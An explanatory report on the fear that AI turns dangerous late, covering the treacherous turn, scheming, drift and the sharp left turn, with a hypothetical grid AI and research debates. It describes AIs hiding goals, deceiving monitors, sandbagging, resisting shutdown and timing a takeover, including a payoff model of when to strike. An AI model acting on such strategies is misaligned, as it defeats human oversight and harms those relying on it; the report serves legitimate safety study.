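# The fear that a seemingly safe AI turns dangerous late, and whether extended testing answers it

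## The fear of a late catastrophe and four ways it could happen

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards. Some researchers fear that an AI could pass these tests, behave well for years and then cause severe harm with little warning, an event this report calls a late catastrophe. If they are right, a long run of good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. People who give an AI more and more work because nothing has gone wrong so far would then be increasing the damage it could do without knowing whether that damage has become less likely.

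Imagine an electricity company that puts an AI in charge of balancing supply and demand on a national grid. For the first few months engineers check every decision. They find almost no mistakes, so they check one decision in ten, then one in a hundred, and after five years the company no longer employs anyone who could run the grid by hand. Then one night in January the AI locks its operators out and cuts the power to several large cities. The company needs three weeks to restore it, and thousands of people die of cold. Investigators go through five years of logs and find nothing that would have justified switching the system off.

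People often confuse this fear with fears about other AI harms, many of which are visible from the first day. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes, biased hiring tools and leaks of personal data. Those who fear a late catastrophe also don't expect small failures to grow steadily into a large one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, write in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

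Other harm comes slowly and in plain view, as automation removes jobs, a few firms gain power and people forget how to do what machines now do for them. Grey and Segerie call such risks systemic and note that they can arise without any single AI behaving badly. In the story of the grid, the engineers' fading skills are a gradual harm that anyone could have followed in the company's staffing figures, while the January night is the late catastrophe. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because Grey and Segerie also describe an AI that gradually steers institutions towards its own goals while appearing to serve people, which would be slow but hard to see.

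Deliberate misuse is also a separate matter. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divided expert worries into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. A late catastrophe, like the one in the grid story, is a loss of control.

### Training, deployment and misalignment

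Most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) describes in simplified form. The network attempts a task, at first more or less at random. It then gets a signal about how well its response worked, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful choices more likely. After enough rounds the network does the task well, but its developers can say little about how or why. Deployment is real use, as opposed to training or testing. For the grid AI, it begins with the first command to a real power station.

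An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Training can produce such aims by accident, because it rewards whatever scores well. Grey and Segerie mention a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing, since a paused game never ends in defeat. That failure was easy to spot, but failures are harder to spot when the trainers themselves are wrong about something. Karnofsky points out that they will then reward the wrong answer, and may teach the AI to tell people what they want to hear. Different aims can also lead to the same good behaviour in every situation included in training, and the difference shows only when the situation changes.

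Researchers call such a change distribution shift, meaning that the situations an AI meets later differ from those it was trained or tested on. A grid AI trained only on data from mild winters meets one in its first hard frost. A long record of success can be badly misleading after such a shift, and Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with physics in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newton's mechanics made superb predictions in many fields, but it fails at speeds close to that of light. The advance signs of this failure were tiny, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

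### Four explanations for the same blackout

The investigators could explain the January blackout in four ways, and each would have called for a different test.

The AI may have been misaligned from early on and hidden its aims because it understood that the company would retrain or replace it if they came out. It then cooperated until nobody could manage without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn. Karnofsky compares the problem to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career. A test could expose such an AI only if it gave the AI what looked like a real chance to act on its aims and get away with it.

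It is hard to test what an AI would do with a real chance to overpower people. Volkswagen built cars that switched on their emissions controls only in the laboratory and gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company partly by measuring cars on real roads. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test on an AI, because it would mean giving the AI that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine making a co-worker mock dictator of a town to learn how he would rule a country. The test falls short because he knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. A developer could trick a weak AI into believing that it holds a decisive weapon, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one that will someday hold a real weapon and understand it in detail.

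The blackout might instead have happened without any plot, because the AI's abilities outgrew its alignment, which Soares calls the sharp left turn. The company might have kept improving its system until it could trade on energy markets and write its own control software. The training that made it a careful grid operator would have taught it nothing about how to use those new powers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave humans tastes suited to the food around them. Nobody could have predicted from those tastes that humans would invent sucralose, an artificial sweetener. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the argument, summarizes it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) as the claim that training an AI does not let anyone predict what it will want long afterward. He objects that the same reasoning would condemn any human descendants whose values change.

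A test for outgrown alignment would have to examine the AI at its later level of ability and in the new domains, but that system does not exist at the time of testing. Karnofsky likens the difficulty to studying human medicine on lab mice. He expected it to ease as AIs grew more capable, and to some extent it has. In 2022 he could find hardly any systems that deceived their supervisors. Grey and Segerie describe a later laboratory experiment in which a model did so strategically when it believed its developers might retrain it. But the gap between today's system and the next one remains.

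The AI may also have drifted, meaning that its behaviour changed gradually as it ran because of memory, long context (the text a model has in front of it as it works), further learning or contact with other AIs. Say the grid AI keeps notes for itself. In its second year it writes that manual overrides tend to come just before voltage problems. A year later it reads the note and writes a firmer one, and by the fifth year it treats its operators' commands as faults to work around. No single note would have alarmed a reader. Transcend's *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* describes the same mechanism on a small scale, in which an AI works alone for a long session and each output becomes context for the next.

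Longer thinking could have a similar effect. In *AI might surprise itself by going rogue*, machine-learning researcher David Krueger describes someone so busy with career and family that they never ask whether this is the life they want. Then they get a few weeks alone, decide it isn't, and quit their job. An AI might similarly reflect on its values, conclude that obeying humans is not the best way to fulfil them, and pass the thought on to other copies of itself. Krueger thinks this is hard to test for because AIs will probably think for longer in deployment than in testing. To catch drift, a test would have to give the AI as much memory, reflection, learning and contact with others as it will have in deployment.

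The AI may also have met a rare trigger for the first time, without having changed at all. A trigger is the condition that sets off the harmful behaviour, such as a date, an opportunity or a level of ability. On the night of the blackout, it might have been the combination of a record frost, two power lines failing within a minute and an operator's command that contradicted the AI's forecast. The system would have responded just as badly to that combination on its first day. Krueger thinks that AIs may have a latent potential to grab power that they do not know about until the right opportunity comes along. He compares them to the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*, who keeps surprising himself with how far he will go. If the trigger is an item of world news, most copies of an AI may meet it at once. To reveal the behaviour, a test would have to include the trigger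 or something close enough to set off the same response. Testers who do not know the trigger can only try a wider range of situations.

The four explanations can combine. An opportunity to seize control may be the moment a scheming AI has waited for, or it may be a novel situation that tempts an AI with no prior plan. A good enough inspection of a scheming AI's reasoning might reveal its plan in advance, but an AI that does not expect its own betrayal has no plan to find yet. Krueger suspects that if many copies of an AI ever go rogue together, the cause may well be something other than coherent scheming. He supports this with analogies from human life, not measurements, so it is a reason to look beyond hidden plots but does not show how common each kind of failure would be.

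### What "late" means

Five years sounds like a long test, but how much it tests depends on what sort of system ran for those five years.

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. If it also has no memory and handles each request separately, it is in the same state for its millionth request as for its first. A developer with enough computers could therefore collect as many separate samples in an afternoon as a year of use would provide. If one request in 100 million contains a trigger, a model that handles a million requests a day will meet it after about 100 days on average, while a model that handles a thousand a day will need more than 270 years. "Late" in this case means "after many situations", and the situations have to differ, because a million routine requests reveal little about how the model will handle an unusual one.

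A frozen model's inputs still change over time as the world changes and users bring new problems. A date in the text could itself be a trigger. Testers can already include future dates in their prompts, but not events that haven't happened yet.

The length of a test matters for a system that remembers or learns. If a thousand copies run for one day each, none of them gains more than a day's experience. But calendar time is only a rough measure of experience. Hanson, discussing how fast AIs and human descendants might change, doubts that clock time matters much compared with the rate of events experienced, and the same point applies to testing. Testers who can feed a system a month of events in an hour may age it quickly, provided they feed those events in order to one continuous copy.

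New versions complicate the count further. If the electricity company replaced its model every year, its five-year record is five records of one year each. Part of the evidence carries over, because the developer, the training methods and the engineers may have stayed the same, but evidence about one set of weights does not. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the internals of a smarter successor are likely to differ from those of the AI that people studied. If the new version inherits the old one's notes, it may also inherit any drift that has built up in them.

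### Two answers about testing

Hanson argued in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that an AI's values show constantly in its ordinary behaviour, and that its makers and customers, who bear the losses from most failures, have good reason to test it in unusual situations and check it for deception. He has since added that people may have a long time to react to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they want, rather than a single early chance to shape the AIs.

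Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can safely test an AI only while it sees no realistic option of killing everyone, but what matters is how an AI behaves when it does see one. Developers would therefore have to succeed on the first try, relying on a theory of how AI minds change without having been able to test it under the real conditions.

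## The treacherous turn, in which an AI waits until it cannot be stopped

An AI that wants something its operators would never allow has good reason to behave well while they can still stop it. This is the basis of the treacherous turn, which Bostrom describes in chapter 8 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An online excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, begins with a story about how people might come to trust such an AI. As AI spreads into cars, factories and armies, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgment, engineers build smarter ones, and such accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AIs are safer. A research group then tests a far more general AI in a closed environment, finds that its behaviour inspires more confidence as its intelligence grows,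 and lets it out.

The conclusion that smarter AI is safer was correct for the trucks and drones, which did harm because they were not clever enough. It is wrong for an AI whose aims conflict with ours, because extra intelligence helps that AI achieve its aims. Bostrom writes that such an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, but strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough.

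### Four premises

The argument assumes that the AI has a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake, and that this goal conflicts with what people want. Suppose training has given the grid AI the final goal of holding the grid's frequency at exactly 50 hertz, whatever happens to the customers. Customers disturb the frequency whenever they switch on a heater, so the AI could achieve this goal more easily with fewer customers.

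It must also know that engineers are watching and would retrain it if they discovered what it wanted. Without that knowledge it would start disconnecting people in its first week, and the company would fix the problem.

The AI must also plan over long periods. One that cares only about tonight's grid frequency gains nothing by waiting five years. And it must expect to grow stronger, because an AI whose chances will never improve has no reason to delay an attempt. In the grid story, the AI grows stronger as the company checks fewer of its decisions and lets its engineers go.

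If all four premises hold, a test of the AI's behaviour gives the same result whether or not the AI shares its operators' aims. Grey and Segerie compare this to King Lear, who divided his kingdom among his daughters according to how much each said she loved him. They also think current AIs already have the necessary abilities in some form, since they can deceive, understand their circumstances and plan strategically. That supports the premises about ability, but it does not show whether any AI has a conflicting goal that lasts for years.

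### Turns without a long plot

Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly. In one of his variants, the AI has nothing to hide for most of its existence. Its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already too strong to stop, it implants them. Otherwise it hides the idea until it is strong enough. Someone who read all its thoughts in the first year would have found no plot, and the concealment might last years or no time at all.

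The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objects that such an AI would have failed much earlier. As Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, recounts in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Loosemore imagines an AI that carries out a plan despite knowing that it contradicts everything people meant by the goal. He asks why the AI wouldn't have disregarded what people meant all along. Asked to put a red block on a green block, it might have written a sonnet, and its programmers would have noticed that something was wrong.

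This works well against an AI that generally ignores what people mean, but less well against the one that wants a happy sponsor, which would avoid writing a sonnet when asked for blocks because that would annoy the sponsor. Such an AI can understand perfectly what people want and act on it for years because doing so serves its goal, without caring about it for its own sake.

In another of Bostrom's variants, the AI may not care whether it survives, because it expects that if the programmers shut it down, they will build a somewhat different AI with a similar goal. It may even choose to malfunction in some interesting or reassuring way. The engineers who study the failure then believe they have learned something about how AIs go wrong, and they trust the next system more. Finding and fixing a fault would normally count in favour of testing, but here it would advance the AI's goal.

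### When waiting pays

*Treacherous Turn*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives another reason, besides the threat of retraining, for the AI's behaviour to change at a certain level of ability. An agent gains from trading with others while it is weak, but can take what it wants once it is strong enough. There may be no clear point at which the AI becomes strong enough. If its chances of success improve gradually, it has to decide when they are good enough.

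A small model, offered only as an illustration with invented numbers, shows what that decision depends on. The AI can try to seize control once. Success is worth 1 to it, and failure is worth 0. Its chance of success is p now and grows by g each period. In each period there is also a chance r that its developers replace it or retrain it to want something else, which is worth 0 as well. If the AI acts now, its expected payoff is p. If it waits one period and then acts, it is still in place with probability 1 − r and succeeds with probability p + g. Waiting pays while

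(1 − r)(p + g) > p,

so the AI acts once p reaches g(1 − r)/r. Each extra period adds the same amount g to its chances, but it puts at risk everything the AI has gained so far, and that stake keeps growing. Once acting beats waiting for one more period, it therefore beats waiting for several.

In the table's three cases, p starts at 0 and rises in steps of g = 0.05. The AI in the last row therefore acts at 0.10, the first step above its threshold.

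| Risk of replacement per period (r) | Threshold for p | Periods before it acts | Chance it is still in place | Chance of a successful takeover overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 38% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.40 | 0.075 | 2 | 36% | 4% |

With a replacement risk of 0.05, an AI that lasts long enough strikes when it is almost sure to win. If each period lasts three months, it will have behaved well for nearly five years by then. With a risk of 0.20, four out of five attempts fail, and with a risk of 0.40, nine out of ten do. Such attempts could still do terrible damage, but people would learn from them that something was wrong.

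How long the AI waits does not depend on how fast it grows stronger. If p starts at zero, it reaches the threshold after (1 − r)/r periods, because g cancels out. Faster growth makes the eventual attempt more likely to work without delaying it, and if p reaches 1 before the threshold, the AI acts sooner. A late and decisive turn therefore requires a low risk of replacement. Even at the low risk in the first row, developers replace 62% of the AIs before they act.

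*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. In its model, a misaligned AI that is patient enough, or that faces a significant risk of shutdown, has a strong incentive to remove human control pre-emptively. The only exceptions are AIs with contrived goals that value being switched off above continuing to run. But the paper shows only that the AI gains from taking control "sooner or later", and the timing matters a great deal for testers. All three AIs in the table eventually confront humans if they last, one after two periods with poor odds and another after nineteen with excellent odds.

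The model also assumes that the AI knows its odds of success. An AI that overrates them will act too early and probably fail. One that underrates them will wait longer than it needs to, and its developers may replace it before it acts.

### Successors and rewards for cooperation

Replacement counts as a total loss in this model, but it need not be one if the next AI wants the same thing. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" to mean that an AI does well in training in order to gain power for itself or other AIs later. In his example, set in what was then the future, OpenAI trains a GPT-6 that cannot escape, a GPT-7 the next year, and a GPT-8 that can escape the year after. GPT-6 wants to create a certain data structure. It might keep this goal through its own training by behaving as the company wants, but that would help only if GPT-8 has the goal too. GPT-6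 would have to influence how OpenAI trains GPT-7 while under constant monitoring, and GPT-7 would have to do the same for GPT-8.

Similar training may give GPT-6 and GPT-8 similar goals. GPT-6 could then support GPT-8's escape without having shaped GPT-8, which would be easier. This resembles the variant in which Bostrom's AI accepts its own shutdown.

In the waiting model, let s be the chance that a replacement has the same goal and takes over its predecessor's position. The goal is then lost with probability r(1 − s) per period instead of r. If r is 0.4 and half of all successors share the goal, the threshold rises from 0.075 to 0.20. If nine in ten do, the formula gives 1.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the line of AIs keeps waiting as long as its chances keep improving. Replacing a model every year therefore makes a company safer only if the new model has a different goal from the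 old one. Training the new model on similar data with similar methods gives little assurance that it will.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population of AIs that people copy, modify and retire. An aligned AI leaves part of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one keeps everything for its own goal and can therefore grow faster. Monitors detect a misaligned AI with some probability and confiscate part of what it has. Misaligned AIs spread if their expected loss from confiscation is smaller than the share that aligned AIs give away. For example, if aligned AIs leave humans 30% of their resources and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs, the monitors must confiscate more than 60% of what each caught AI has to stop the spread.

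The result is less reassuring when the monitors are AIs from the same population, because they become worse at detecting misalignment as it spreads among them. Misaligned AIs then die out below a tipping point and take over above it. In the same model, a capable AI has a reason to appear less capable than it is if ability and alignment are unrelated. Developers who were fooled would underestimate the AI's chance of success.

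The AI may also value cooperation for its own sake. Suppose it gets c for each period in which it cooperates. The threshold becomes (c + g(1 − r))/r. With r at 0.2 and g at 0.05, a c of 0.1 delays the turn by raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.70. Fewer AIs reach the higher threshold, since it takes 14 periods and only about 4% are still in place by then, but an attempt by one of them is much more likely to succeed. If c is larger than r, the AI never acts, because cooperating until its developers replace it is worth more to it than certain victory.

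*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes creating "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents could hold their own resources. A-corps could provide such a reward. One worry is that they would hasten a treacherous turn by giving AIs means that they could not otherwise easily assemble. *How to Count AIs* replies that misaligned AIs would look for resources anyway, in less visible ways. Authorities could monitor A-corps, seize their assets and dissolve them, and other A-corps would have reason to keep a treacherous one in check. In the waiting model, A-corps raise the value of cooperation and perhaps the risk of getting caught, but they may also make the AI grow stronger faster. It is an open question which effect would be larger.

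### Would the AI give itself away first?

An AI has to learn to deceive before it can hide its aims for years, and its first attempts might be poor. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experimenting with weaker AIs to find the conditions that produce one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how its evaluation team tried this in simple environments, where no turn arose by itself.

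In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel proposes that an AI will usually find it easier to have human values than to fake them. He calls this the Value Learning Thesis. It applies to an AI that has little computing power to spare and that people teach consistently and thoroughly as it grows from below human intelligence to roughly human level. He reasons that lies soon become complicated to maintain, and that people who live for a long time in a foreign culture often adopt it sincerely because that takes less effort than acting. Goertzel allows that the thesis may hold for some AI designs more than others, and he does not claim to have proven it.

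In one scenario, an AI that lacks human values would reveal this before it became good at hiding it. Its early lies would be as easy to spot as a small child's, and developers would catch them. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* notes that people sometimes call this scenario the "sordid stumble".

Today's language models, however, first learn to predict enormous amounts of human text, and *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* argues that they pick up deceit from it by copying people, so they do not have to invent it. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries things out and is rewarded for the results, can then strengthen the deceit. Because the rewards are sparse and sometimes mistaken, a deceitful habit may be credited with a success while something else is blamed for a failure. The habit can therefore grow stronger before it is effective.

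The grid AI may never tell a clumsy first lie. If engineers reward it for reports that they find convincing, it learns from the first week which reports convince them and gradually gets better at writing them, with no point at which it switches from honesty to lying.

What developers do after they catch an AI lying also matters. The stumble is useful if they look for the cause and remove it, but if they only train the AI until they see no more lies, it may still lie in ways they can't see. The laboratory experiment in which a model deceived its developers to avoid retraining was a useful stumble because researchers saw it happen, though they can't learn from it how many cases they have missed.

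Even an AI skilled at deception would have to keep it up for as long as it waited. Suppose that each day it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a slip that someone notices and understands. Its chance of going five years undetected is then 16%. If the daily chance of a slip is 1 in 10,000, that rises to 83%. If a thousand copies work at once and their slips are independent, each copy must slip less than once in a million days for the group to have a better than 16% chance of going five years undetected. In practice, the copies would tend to make the same mistakes in the same situations, so slips would be rarer overall but more conspicuous.

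Carlsmith adds that scheming takes extra thought, which may reduce the AI's performance. The AI has to work out why it should play along and keep checking whether its chance has come. Developers can add to this burden by giving it less time, by making it reason in text that people can read, and by making real opportunities hard to tell from traps. But a patient schemer's best cover is usually to do its job properly, and it only has to lie when someone asks about its aims or when honest work would reveal them.

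The goal also has to last. Training continues to adjust an AI that is only pretending to be safe, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that this would keep changing its goals. Many different hidden goals would produce the same good behaviour, so training would not hold any particular one in place, and the goal might drift. An AI might try to prevent this by making its performance collapse if the goal changes, but he considers this hard for any AI that is not vastly superhuman. A model that is no longer being trained doesn't have this problem, but its developers can still replace it.

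### Would training produce such a goal?

An AI's goals may be too short-term to give it a reason to wait. Scheming requires an AI to care about what happens after the episode, Carlsmith's term for the period over which training rewards an AI for results. The AI must also care about outcomes far enough ahead to benefit from waiting. If it wants gold coins over the next six months but cannot escape for at least a year, it gains nothing by waiting.

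In the waiting model, impatience makes an AI act earlier, as a higher risk of replacement does. If the AI in the first row of the table, which acts at 0.95, values success 10% less for each period of delay, it acts at about 0.29 instead. So even moderate impatience turns a late, decisive attempt into an earlier one that will probably fail.

One reply is that companies want AIs that can handle long projects, such as making as much money as possible over the next year, and training for such work may produce goals that extend even further into the future. Another is that if AI progress is fast, an opportunity may come soon enough that even a fairly impatient AI would wait for it. Carlsmith worries about the incentive to train AIs for long projects, but he notes that wanting to make a profit this year is quite different from caring equally about all future time.

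An AI's reason to wait also depends on how ambitious its goal is. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and could make a dozen before its trainers caught it. If a takeover would give it 10^70 paperclips, it will prefer to wait even when its chance of success is tiny. An AI that would be content with one paperclip has far less reason to wait.

Training may also fail to produce a conflicting goal. Goertzel points out that the AIs people build are not random picks from all possible minds, because people design and teach them. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton expects companies to keep training models to follow directions within ethical limits, as they did with GPT-4. To deceive its trainers in pursuit of a hidden goal, such a model would need four properties at once, including goal-directed behaviour.

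Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, a figure he says comes from his gut. His main reason is that a wide variety of goals would lead an AI to scheme, and so to perform well in training, while the goals that would make it perform equally well without scheming are much more specific. He also sees a serious weakness in this argument, because training does not choose goals at random. Before an AI understands its situation, training penalises a long-term goal whenever that goal makes the AI give up reward now. If this pressure is strong enough, the number of goals that favour scheming matters little. Once the AI understands its situation, the same goal can motivate it to perform well, so training no longer removes it.

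The two estimates differ more than the views behind them because they rest on different assumptions. Carlsmith's 25% is for an AI that is already goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat above human level, and that was trained with 2023-style methods on long, varied tasks. Wheaton treats goal-directedness as one of the conditions that would still have to be met.

Such goals may also come from what models read about AI during training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) claims in its subtitle that "AI discourse causes self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". One of its test questions tells a model that it is being trained to remove its misaligned behaviour, and the misaligned answer is to work subtly to preserve its goals. A model that has read many stories about scheming AIs would not have to invent this strategy. If the claim is right, developers might also reduce misalignment by giving models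 more text about AIs that behave well.

Experts have not settled how likely such an AI is or whether people would notice it in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. Power-seeking AI includes AI that seeks power openly, so the figure does not measure how likely a treacherous turn is. Carlsmith thinks fairly simple measures might reduce the risk, such as training AIs on shorter tasks and searching hard for bad goals before the AI understands its situation. He thinks shorter tasks would probably be enough for a good deal of safety research, but a company that wants an AI to run a business for a year has a reason to train it on long ones.

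## The sharp left turn, in which abilities outgrow alignment

In a sharp left turn, an AI's abilities outgrow the training that may really have made it safe for its earlier work, so it can become dangerous without having a hidden goal. Soares set out the argument in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*.

He illustrates this with a fictional company called OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs readily pursue whatever objective the staff describe in English. The staff also train them to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that they get used to shutdown, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. This all works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one AI becomes able to master subjects far from anything it has practised. The training that stopped it from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still works in those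 subjects, but the training that made it accept shutdown does not.

### Why ability would spread further than good aims

Soares starts by observing that very different tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, just as counting apples or coins teaches the same arithmetic. An AI with enough varied training should therefore be good at things it never practised. Similarly, humans reached the moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering.

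Real-world feedback also corrects errors of ability wherever they occur. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, describes an AI whose flawed training data taught it that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with a 2. In real use, it gets a logarithm wrong while modelling a suspension bridge in a storm, and the model gives bad results. Because the AI is trying to make the model work, it finds the mistake and stops relying on the habit, even if no human notices the error.

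Nothing comparable corrects a mistaken goal. The same essay describes developers who try to teach an AI to be nice, while the people who rate its answers score flattery slightly higher. The AI ends up wanting both to do things that seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice the second desire, but it can judge that desire only by what it already values, and the desire won't cause errors in its calculations. An AI that wanted to have the values its trainers intended would fix the problem, but the trainers would first have to make that desire strong enough to override the others.

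Soares thinks growing ability would even erode good behaviour. An AI that reasons well about how to reach a goal will see that it can't reach it if it is switched off. Its trained habit of accepting shutdown is then an obstacle to the goal, and the AI has become good at getting around obstacles. The grid AI, for example, might have learned to obey manual overrides in the control room. Once it writes its own control software, it has to decide how much weight the software should give an override, and nobody trained it to make that decision.

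*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's essay on LessWrong, describes how this could happen within a single training run. Early on, the network is a loose collection of habits that together roughly serve some goals. Training favours whatever scores better, which may be a more coherent agent with one set of goals. But training does not favour an agent that keeps the original goals, so the system's aims can change as its score improves. The reviewer admits to not understanding the problem well, and the mechanism is a conjecture.

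### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument combines a claim about ability, a claim about alignment and a claim about people.

The claim about ability is that one AI will come to perform well in many domains without special training for each. It might do so by learning outside its official training, for instance by writing notes to itself, or by gaining a single skill whose absence had held many others back. For example, an AI that already writes good software and reads contracts well could suddenly do much more with both skills once it understands its own situation and can plan around it. Some versions add that abilities in different domains rise together, or that they rise in a jump. Either would make the turn more dangerous, but the argument doesn't require them.

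According to this argument, alignment methods that worked on earlier versions will stop working during this change, and people will not fix the problem in time. They could fail because the change is too fast, nobody is paying attention, or they see the problem but cannot find a solution.

So the turn does not have to be sharp, despite its name. The grid AI could take two years to learn energy trading and software design while engineers watched every step, and it would still be dangerous if they had no way to keep it aligned. A sudden leap in ability would do no harm if the AI stayed aligned. Soares also doesn't assume that the AI redesigns itself, since humans outstripped other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains.

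### Why a search for hidden intent could find nothing

Before a sharp left turn, an AI may not yet have the harmful aim that a schemer would hide. Someone who could read every thought of OpenMind's AI in its early years might find that it was sincerely willing to be shut down. The AI would also pass a test that offered it a fake chance to escape, even if it believed the chance was real.

The turn could still lead to deception. Soares expects OpenMind's AI to want to avoid shutdown once its abilities have grown, and to deceive people if that helps. It could then wait for an opportunity to act, as a schemer would. If the grid AI had been honest for four years and schemed only in the fifth, investigators could have found evidence of a plot only in that year's logs.

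Inspectors could instead examine why an AI behaves well. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that models must behave well for the right reasons if people are to trust them where nobody can check. Examining an AI's reasons is harder than looking for a plot, because an AI can have the wrong reasons without knowing it. The Goodfire essay suggests that training may favour the wrong reasons. An AI with human-like empathy might stop to ask whether it should be doing something better than solving ten million calculus problems, and so lose out to an AI that simply solves them.

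Good scores on tests of moral judgment do not reassure Soares either. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a chimp with enhanced intelligence would be more willing to give up its hunger drive and eat only for the sake of its genes. He expects AIs to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, and people to feel safer than they are.

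### The evolution analogy and its critics

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, including hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they even invented condoms to prevent it. Their abilities had grown from surviving on the savannah to reaching the moon, but they were still motivated by the same drives.

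Quintin Pope, a critic of the argument, replies that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but they pass on their genes and almost none of what they learned. By his reckoning, a brain that updates itself twice a second does so more than a billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Culture let humans pass on some of their learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no similar store of lost learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model, which learns from humanity's accumulated writing.

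Pope also rejects the lesson about aims. Each person learns afresh, from their own pleasures and pains, in the surroundings where they grow up. Nobody trained modern humans on the savannah and then moved them to cities. Modern humans therefore show what happens when the same learning process runs in a new environment, which is different from putting an already trained AI into one.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points to another difference. Evolution could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. An AI will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its development, so those concepts are more likely to shape what it wants. Carlsmith grants that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it.

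In “Sharp Left Turn” discourse (2025), a review of the dispute, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He replaces it with a fictional designer named Ev, who builds the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gives people a liking for sugar, an aversion to injury and other sensible drives, tests them in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev did roughly what AI developers do when they choose rewards, test the result and release it. People's brains are much the same as when she left, so her surprises come from what they have since learned and built.

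Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think the outcome isn't so bad by evolution's standards. As Byrnes summarizes their case, most people still want children, humanity has not died out, and its descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that this depends on what Ev hoped for. He argues that she could not have predicted the outcome, and that AI developers may be similarly surprised.

The story survives Pope's objection about culture better than Soares's version does, because Byrnes expects that Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years, although culture began long ago. Its weak point is that Ev left people alone for 100,000 years, while AI developers can check on their systems every day.

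### The case that alignment generalises further

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues the opposite of Soares's claim. He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one, so an AI's sense of what people want should generalize further than its ability to act. Small children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text because people love to discuss their values.

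Machine learning offers him some evidence. Developers often train an AI with a reward model, a program that scores the AI's answers. The reward model is often just a small addition to a large network, and it works well even though developers have never put much effort into training it. A judge can also be cautious and assume that an outcome is bad when it doesn't know whether it is good, whereas an AI that has to act in an uncertain world cannot rely on caution alone.

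Byrnes points out that he has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. Similarly, the grid AI could know that nobody wants it to cut off a hospital long before it could think of a scheme that involved doing so.

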